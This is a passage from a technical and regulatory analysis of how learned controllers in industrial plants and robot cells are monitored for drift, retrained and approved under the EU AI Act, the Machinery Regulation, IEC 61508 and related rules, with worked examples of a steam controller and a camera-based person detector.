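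Another remedy is to fit a model that predicts each error from the previous ones and to chart only the part it fails to predict. This restores the false alarm rate but can leave the chart almost unable to detect a shift. Chin and Apley (2008), in *Performance and Robustness of Control Charting Methods*, simulated this remedy with an optimised exponentially weighted moving average chart, which is a similar type, set to give a false alarm every 500 samples. Shift sizes are given in standard deviations of the unpredictable part of each sample.

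| Size of shift | Samples needed, independent data | Samples needed, correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28 | 354 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 130 |
| 3 | 2 | 50 |

The shift is hard to detect because the model adapts to it. The first sample after a shift differs from the forecast by the full size of the shift, but the next forecast already includes 90% of it, so only a tenth remains to be detected. With hourly samples, the smallest shift would take about 15 days to detect, and a false alarm occurs every 21 days even without a shift. A pressure model that relies heavily on the last pressure reading would have the same problem, which is why the model in Example A uses only steam, feed and cooling water.

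Sampling less often is cruder but simple. If readings one minute apart have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation falls by the same proportion with each additional minute, readings half an hour apart have a correlation of only about 0.04. The standard figures then roughly hold again, so the detector raises a false alarm about every ten days and takes about five hours to find a shift of one standard deviation. For minute-by-minute sampling, the standard figures give a detection time of ten minutes, but they ignore the correlation between readings.

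### Recent experiments

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, measured how often five common detectors raise false alarms. The test used US census records with 14 variables to simulate 30 days of monitoring without drift. The population stability index, which compares histograms and is popular in industry, raised false alarms on all 30 days when each day's batch had 50 records, on 12 days with 150 records, and on fewer than two with 200. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions directly, gave less than one false alarm in 30 days at every batch size. On days that did have drift, it detected up to 90% of them. A plant that gets 50 laboratory results a day should therefore be wary of the population stability index.

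The results probably overstate the performance of all five detectors, because each day's records were a fresh random sample and lacked the autocorrelation of plant data. Singh concludes that a stricter threshold for testing many variables at once (the Bonferroni correction) greatly reduces false alarms, but the paper's detailed tables show the same counts with and without it.

Another of Singh's detectors, maximum mean discrepancy, almost never raised a false alarm but missed nearly all the drift at its default settings. This matters because *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* (2026) uses the same measure to monitor a model of sintering, in which a plant heats iron ore until it fuses into lumps. That system grades drift as mild, moderate or severe and updates the model accordingly. During the first few updates it treats all drift as mild, so that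 a brief disturbance does not cause a large change. After each update, the recent data become the new reference. A long series of small changes could add up to a large one without any of them being graded severe, so a plant that used this design should also keep its original reference data for comparison.

*End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (2025) argues that fixed thresholds are unworkable for industrial data because normal conditions keep changing, so it uses a threshold that adjusts to recent data. This should reduce false alarms, but the threshold may also adjust to fouling and fail to flag it. Combining an adjustable threshold with a fixed outer limit would be safer.

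*BALLAST* (2026) comes closer to a control loop. It uses a simulated copy of the plant to check whether control actions are safe. To test what happens when the copy is out of date, the developers altered its valves and pumps and left the main simulation unchanged. Beyond about 15% drift, the model needed retraining. The developers estimate that this would take two to four days, but they haven't measured it. The experiment indicates how much mismatch the safety check tolerates, but not whether anyone would notice the mismatch in time, because the developers did not test their separate monitor on equipment that was really wearing out.

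### What should follow an alarm

*A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) describes a system for 3D printing that responds to an alarm by pausing the monitoring and adjusting the model automatically. This would be a poor response in a hazardous plant because it amounts to continuing learning, would adapt the model to a faulty sensor as readily as to a fouled condenser, and switches off the detector while the model is changing.

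An alarm is better treated as a reason to trust the controller less. The statistics can't determine how much less, because they show that something has changed and not that it is dangerous. A shift of 20 millibars hardly matters if the column normally runs 500 millibars below its trip, but matters a lot if the gap is 50. Engineers should therefore work backwards from the safety margin. In Example A they might agree on these steps before the controller starts:

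| Situation | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm, with plenty of margin | Check the sensors, the feed and the condenser | The operator on shift |
| No cause found by the end of the shift | Narrow the range of steam flows the controller may use | The operator, following a written rule |
| The error uses up half the margin | Switch to conventional control | The control system, at a limit set by the safety engineer |
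| The pressure reaches the trip setting | Shut off the steam | The safety instrumented system |

Anyone on shift should be able to restrict the controller, but only the person responsible for approving it should be able to restore its full range. Otherwise an operator under pressure to save steam may reset the alarm. Approval of a corrected model is a separate question.

The order of the steps depends on the plant. Operators can switch to conventional control first if the column can waste some steam for a day. At Yokkaichi, where switching off the model means adjusting two valves by hand, they would want to find the cause first. A chart that takes ten hours to react cannot protect against a bad batch of feed that can raise the pressure in ten minutes, so that protection has to come from the limits on the controller and the trip.

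Example B has no prediction error to chart, so the factory would need a separate entry log, as in testing, for instance from a laser scanner. Even with that log, a single robot cell would have too few misses to chart. If the miss rate rose tenfold, from one person in 500,000 to one in 50,000, a cell with 5,000 entries a year would see about one miss in ten years. Across 300 such cells, misses would rise from about three a year to 30, and the manufacturer could notice within months. If the manufacturer confirms such a rise, every cell should switch to the scanner or stop.

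### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act makes the provider of a high-risk system responsible for collecting such evidence. The consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires the provider to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to use the data to evaluate whether the system still complies. The effort must be proportionate to the risk. Where relevant, the analysis must include interactions with other AI systems, which would matter if a second learned controller ran the cooling water. The data may come from the plants that use the system, so a vendor should secure access to the data in its sales contract.

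The provider must write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation. The Commission had the power to impose a binding template for the plan, but the European Union removed that power in July 2026 to give providers more flexibility. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. For pressure equipment and other Section A products, a provider can build the plan into a monitoring system it already has under the product law, if the protection is equivalent.

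If monitoring does not prevent a serious incident, Article 73 requires the provider to report it to the authority in the country where it happened. The law firm CMS explains that the report is due as soon as the provider has established a causal link, and at most 15 days after it learns of the incident. Jones Walker (2025), another law firm, gives deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on severity and type. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 73*.

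A recital to the AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists what counts as a serious incident: death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. The list does not include drift alone or near misses. If a drifting controller sets off the trip three times in a month and nobody is hurt, Article 73 requires no report, although other plants with the same model would need to know about those trips. The European Commission published draft guidance with practical examples in September 2025, after the Act's deadline of 2 August.

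Articles 72 and 73 do not apply directly to machinery such as the robot in Example B, at least until the Commission writes equivalent duties into the Machinery Regulation. Where that Regulation requires a one-year record of safety decisions, the record would supply some of the data. For other products, the amendment postponed the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, but not the two articles. In practice, the duties should therefore begin when that rule takes effect, in December 2027 for critical infrastructure and August 2028 for pressure equipment.

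Article 15(4), as quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, with backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. It also requires developers of systems that keep learning in service to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and to address any such feedback loops with suitable measures.

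The rule fits control loops awkwardly because every output influences the next input. It makes most sense when applied to training data. Suppose the controller in Example A retrains every night and runs the column at a slightly higher pressure each day because this saves steam. Each night's data make the higher pressure look more normal to the model, and the pressure moves closer to the trip point. To break this loop, the provider could include a fixed set of early data in every training run and prevent the controller from changing its own limits. The rule doesn't cover a frozen model, even though a frozen model also shapes the data that engineers later use to judge it.

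None of these articles sets a numerical limit on drift. IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 set numbers for dangerous failures but not for a model's growing error, because they do not cover the monitoring of trained models. A single limit would hardly suit both a reactor and a hotel, so the provider has to choose one. If the provider records the limit in the monitoring plan, along with the safety margin it is based on, an authority can check after an accident whether the plant was still within the limit that day.

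## Retraining and updating without losing approval

When a monitor detects drift, engineers often want to install a new version of the model. Under the two EU laws, whether the old approval still holds depends largely on whether the manufacturer planned the change before the first assessment. The functional safety standards require engineers to analyse every change to a safety system, planned or not.

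### Substantial modification of a machine

In Article 3(16) of the Machinery Regulation, the European Union defines a *substantial modification* as a physical or digital change to a machine that is already on the market or in service. The change must meet all of these conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It makes the machine need a guard or protective device that involves altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

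A company that makes such a change legally becomes the manufacturer and must repeat the machine's conformity assessment. If the change affects the safety of only one machine in a production line, the assessment covers only that machine.

The last condition suits mechanical alterations better than retraining. Suppose the factory in Example B retrains the network on its own images, and the new version misses more kneeling workers. The factory could restore safety by connecting a laser scanner to the safety circuit, which would meet the condition. It makes more sense to judge the machine as modified, which needs a scanner, even if the factory argues that the retraining was never substantial because it could reinstall the old model without adding a device. Almost any software change is reversible and would escape the definition under that argument.

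The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) expects the new definitions to require those who modify machinery to assess the risk. This takes a lot of work for a retrained detector, because the factory can't know whether the risk has increased without measuring how often the new version misses people.

Dealers face a stricter test than factories. Under Article 17, an importer or distributor becomes the manufacturer if it modifies a product so that compliance "might be affected", even if the change requires no new guards. A dealer who retrains a customer's cameras could therefore take on manufacturer's duties that the customer would avoid by doing the same work itself.

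### Changes to a certified type

A manufacturer's own planned retraining is never a substantial modification, however much it changes the model. But if a notified body has certified the camera system as a type (module B), the manufacturer must inform that body of every modification that may affect conformity. The body examines the new version, carries out any relevant tests and issues an addition to the certificate. Almost any retraining of a person detector could affect conformity, so in practice each new version needs an addition.

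This rule concerns the approved type, which is the design for units the manufacturer will sell. The European Union does not state whether the manufacturer also needs the addition before sending the new model to robot cells already in use. The manufacturer would be wise to wait, because it must correct any product it has reason to believe does not conform.

A type certificate lasts at most five years. The notified body can renew it without new tests only if neither the type nor the state of the art has changed. Person detection is improving quickly, so even a frozen model may need a full review after five years.

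Module H, in which the notified body approves the manufacturer's quality system, suits frequent retraining better. The manufacturer must tell the notified body about intended changes to that system. If the system already covers how staff collect images, train a model and decide whether to release it, a new version made under those procedures does not change the system and needs no separate approval. The notified body audits the manufacturer regularly and may also visit unannounced. This is the closest thing in machinery law to approving a retraining process in advance, and how well it works depends heavily on whether the auditors understand the release tests.

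### The AI Act's exemption for planned changes

The AI Act has its own definition of a substantial change, which matters for high-risk systems in pressure equipment and critical infrastructure. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis from a Brussels think tank, explains that a change is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment and either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The change does not have to require a new guard, so the threshold is lower than for machines.

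The European Commission's text of *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with its present user. For systems that continue to learn in service, paragraph 4 does not treat a change as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. CERRE adds that such changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

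This exception probably does not cover a frozen model that engineers retrain every spring. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", and retraining by engineers is not automatic. The provider can instead rely on the definition, which already excludes changes planned in the initial assessment. Either way, the plan has to exist before that assessment and be specific, because a statement that the provider will "retrain as needed" does not determine any changes in advance.

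CERRE treats routine retraining on fresh data of the same kind as a grey area. Its example is a recruitment tool whose performance shifts slightly between groups of applicants after each retraining. Retraining could similarly make a learned steam controller better on average but worse with an unusual feed. CERRE also points out that providers choose how broad to make the first assessment. The vendor in Example A could have steam valve openings of up to 70% assessed at the start, even if it first sells the controller with a limit of 60%. That means more initial testing but fewer assessments later.

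When a modified product needs a new assessment, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules allows manufacturers to keep test results for aspects that the modification does not affect, as CERRE notes. For a retrained network, the test results for the processor and the surrounding code may still be valid, but the manufacturer has to repeat the tests of the network's performance.

*Article 96*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. In June 2026, CERRE still described them as forthcoming and proposed lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial, similar to those for medical device software. Such lists would help vendors of learned controllers, especially if they covered changes to thresholds and safeguards, which can matter as much as new parameters.

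The European Union confirms in recital 39 of the July 2026 amendment that a significant design change ends an older system's grace period. Older systems never had an initial assessment under the AI Act in which their providers could have planned changes. A single major retraining could therefore bring an old controller under the full set of duties.

### Planned learning in machines

Machinery manufacturers do not get the exception in Article 43(4), because Article 43 is not one of the few provisions that still apply directly to machinery, or one of those that the delegated acts for machinery must reflect.

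Article 11, which is on the list, requires the technical documentation set out in Annex IV of the AI Act, including a description of any predetermined changes. A robot manufacturer may therefore have to document its planned learning in detail without receiving the exemption that this documentation supports under the AI Act. The Commission can't easily fix this, because its new power doesn't cover the definition of substantial modification or the rules on certificates.

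Under the Machinery Regulation's definition, learning that the manufacturer planned is not a substantial modification, so a factory does not become a manufacturer by allowing it. But the rule on changes to an approved type has no exception for planned learning, and the ban on hazardous changes during learning applies even to changes the manufacturer planned carefully.

In Example B, planned learning is therefore practical only if there is also a scanner that the cameras cannot override. With that scanner in place, the manufacturer would gain little by making the model part of the safety function.

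### Impact analysis and management of change

Under the 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3, developers may modify safety software only after an authorised request that gives the reasons for the change and the hazards it could affect. They then carry out an *impact analysis* to find out which parts of the system and which lifecycle phases the change affects, and must repeat every phase from the earliest affected one onward. The 2025 draft of the third edition keeps a separate clause on software modification.

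In a conventional program, impact analysis reduces retesting. If a programmer corrects the time delay in a pressure trip, for example, the voting logic for the three transmitters may not need a complete new test. Retraining can change every parameter of a network at once, so the analysis can rarely exclude any part of the network from retesting. The earliest affected phase is usually the specification of the training data.

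The analysis must also cover systems that use the model's output. CERRE illustrates this with a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses the estimate to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first system's vendor retrains and improves it under a plan approved in advance. The second system then receives estimates unlike those its maker tested it on, and it may perform worse although nobody has changed it. The same could happen in a chemical plant if a learned controller takes its temperature reading from a soft sensor that another vendor updates.

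IEC 61511 requires a *management of change* procedure for the safety instrumented system, except for like-for-like replacements. The learned controller in Example A is outside that system, but major hazard law usually requires a similar procedure for the rest of the plant. In the United States, OSHA's process safety rule covers changes to process technology and equipment. The employer has to consider the technical basis of the change and its effect on safety, and somebody has to authorise it. The EU's Seveso III Directive requires operators to have procedures for planning modifications.

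OSHA exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification. A new valve of the same model qualifies because its specification determines nearly everything that matters. But two versions of a trained model can meet the same specification and respond very differently to a heavier feed, so a vendor can't justify the exemption for a retrained controller by showing that it has the same inputs, outputs and purpose. Plants also shouldn't treat retraining like the routine tuning of an ordinary control loop.

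### Four changes to Examples A and B

The table assumes that the controller in Example A is high-risk under the AI Act, that a separate trip protects the column, and that a notified body has certified the camera system in Example B.

| Change | A: plant's change procedure | A: AI Act | B: Machinery Regulation | B: IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate a sensor | Maintenance, after checking the training data | No new assessment if the instructions provide for it | Planned maintenance | Short impact analysis and a few staged entries |
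| Retrain the same architecture on new data | Full review, including the trip's demand rate | No new assessment if planned and within assessed limits | Addition to the certificate, or release under module H | Repeat the data, training and validation work |
| Widen the operating range | New hazard analysis | New assessment unless the first one covered the wider range | New approval if the manufacturer does it, possibly substantial if the factory does | Return to the hazard analysis |
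| Switch on continuing learning | Approve fixed limits, not each version | Exempt only if assessed at the start | Notified body must accept the learning process | No accepted route for this use |

**Recalibration** can change what the controller does, even if it looks harmless. Suppose a pressure transmitter on the column read 30 millibars too high while the training data was being collected, and the model learned to cut the steam at a certain displayed pressure. After a technician corrects the transmitter, it shows that figure only when the true pressure is 30 millibars higher than before, so the controller acts later. The plant should check which calibration the training records reflect before it corrects the instrument. In Example B, adjusting a camera's exposure can have a similar effect on the network.

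Retraining the steam controller can change the demand rate on the trip, so the reviewer should compare the new version's expected excursion rate with the demand rate in the trip's specification. In Example B, the manufacturer has to test the new parameters on saved recordings.

**A wider operating range** may involve no new software. The plant in Example A might raise the steam limit from 60% to 70%, which requires engineers to recheck the condenser, the relief valve and the trip. In Example B, the factory might move the robot cell from an indoor hall to a loading bay exposed to sun and rain. The factory has arguably not modified the machine by "physical or digital means", so the Machinery Regulation's definition of substantial modification may not apply. But the cameras are now working outside their certified conditions, and the version log has no record of the change. The factory's duties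 as an employer then matter more than product law.

Continuing learning is manageable in Example A if the plant approves fixed limits on the steam valve and designs the trip to match them. In Example B, each nightly parameter update would be a modification under IEC 61508, requiring 365 authorised requests and impact analyses a year. A robot manufacturer that had relied on the narrow reading of "self-evolving" to assess a frozen built-in model itself would have to use a notified body if it switched on learning, under either reading of the term.

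### An update procedure that an assessor can follow

None of the regimes prescribes a complete procedure for retraining. A defensible procedure starts with saving a fixed copy of everything that determines the new version's behaviour: the training data and labels, the training program and its settings, the parameters, the detection threshold and the code that prepares the inputs. Engineers should be able to rebuild the version from these records a year later. They should also record why they retrained, because if the problem was a faulty thermometer, the right response was to repair it instead.

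Someone other than the developers should finalize the acceptance tests before training starts, and the tests should include a comparison with the installed version. If the new network in Example B misses anyone the old one detected, engineers should investigate, even if the overall miss rate has improved. They will usually add recordings of the missed people to the next training set, so they must replace those recordings in the test set with new ones.

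The next step is a trial in shadow mode, without control authority. Suppose the maker of Example B runs it this way in 300 robot cells for a month, with laser scanners logging every entry. At 5,000 entries a year per cell, that gives 125,000 entries:

| True miss rate of the new version | Expected misses in the trial | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 (ten times the limit) | 2.5 | 92% |
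| 1 in 250,000 (twice the limit) | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 in 500,000 (at the limit) | 0.25 | 22% |

The trial will therefore catch a very bad version but not a slightly bad one. The acceptance tests have to do that.

A trial without control authority is less informative for Example A. If the new controller would open the steam valve to 55% while the installed one holds it at 50%, the next pressure reading shows the result of 50%. Engineers can see where the two controllers disagree, but not how the column would have responded to the new one. A simulator can estimate some of those responses, but engineers have to learn the rest from a staged release. In the first week, the plant might let the new version set the valve within 2 percentage points of the conventional controller's command, then within 5, and only later anywhere in its full range. For Example B, the maker might first release the update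 to ten cells that also have scanners able to stop the arm.

The release plan should state in advance what ends each stage and what triggers a *rollback*, which means reinstalling the previous version. The site should store the old version and its settings, and staff should practise the switch. Rollback is not always safe, because the old version may perform worse than the new one if the plant has recalibrated a transmitter or changed its feed since the old version ran. In that case, the column should go back to conventional control, and the robot should stop or rely on its scanner.

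### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves some retraining in advance. Congress gave it explicit power to do so in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later. A manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without another marketing submission. The plan has three parts:

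- A description of the modifications, which should be limited in number and specific enough to test.
- A modification protocol, which covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and how updates reach users.
- An impact assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

For example, the maker of software that detects tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan would name the source of the images, the separate test set and the minimum sensitivity. The maker could not use the plan to release a version that failed the test, and would normally need a new submission to change the device's intended use.

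The model transfers well to Example B because one manufacturer supplies the same network to every factory, can test each version on a common set of recordings, and can send one update to all customers. A notified body could examine a plan of this kind as part of a module H quality system.

This approach is harder to apply to Example A, where each column may have its own model trained on its own records. The FDA's guidance does allow updates that differ between sites, but a test set from one column is of little use for checking another column's model. The vendor would have to standardize the test method instead of the test data. It might require every plant to run 200 disturbances in its own simulator, including a heavier feed and a loss of cooling, and reject any version that lets the pressure rise more than halfway from normal to the trip point. The same rule then works for columns with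 very different gaps between those two pressures.

This approach is weak at plants with poor records, because a poor simulator makes the test easy. The plan therefore needs minimum standards for site data, and someone has to check that each site meets them. For medical devices, the FDA reviews the plan for the whole country. A learned controller that a plant trains for itself may have no outside reviewer, so the plant has to review the plan through its own change procedure. It seems reasonable for these plants to approve retraining within fixed limits in advance and to review any change to those limits separately.

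### Liability after an update

If an approved update injures someone, the manufacturer may still have to pay compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and an injured person must prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was negligent.

Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they judge whether it was defective. According to recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The maker of a camera system that keeps learning could not defend itself by showing that the model was safe when delivered.

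Normally a manufacturer can escape liability if the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from something within its control, either an update or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates or if it consents to somebody else's modification. A vendor that gives factories a tool for retraining the network may therefore share responsibility for how they use it. A better version released later does not by itself make the old one defective.

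A factory that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it into service, is liable as a manufacturer. The Directive takes its definition of substantial modification from product safety law where that law has one, so the uncertainty about whether retraining a machine counts as substantial modification also affects liability. A substantial modification also starts a new ten-year period for claims. Planned learning that is not a substantial modification does not restart the period, but the manufacturer remains liable for what the model learns.

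Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and they cannot claim for property used exclusively for professional purposes. If the column in Example A ruptures, its owner cannot use the Directive to recover the cost of the column, but neighbours can claim for injuries and for damage to their homes. The owner may be the defendant, because the Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use.

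Update records also matter in court. A judge can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to. The same presumption applies if the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm. Recital 46 includes products that lack a legally required means of logging their operation. If the maker of Example B cannot show which version was running when the arm struck a worker, it may have to prove that the camera system was not defective.
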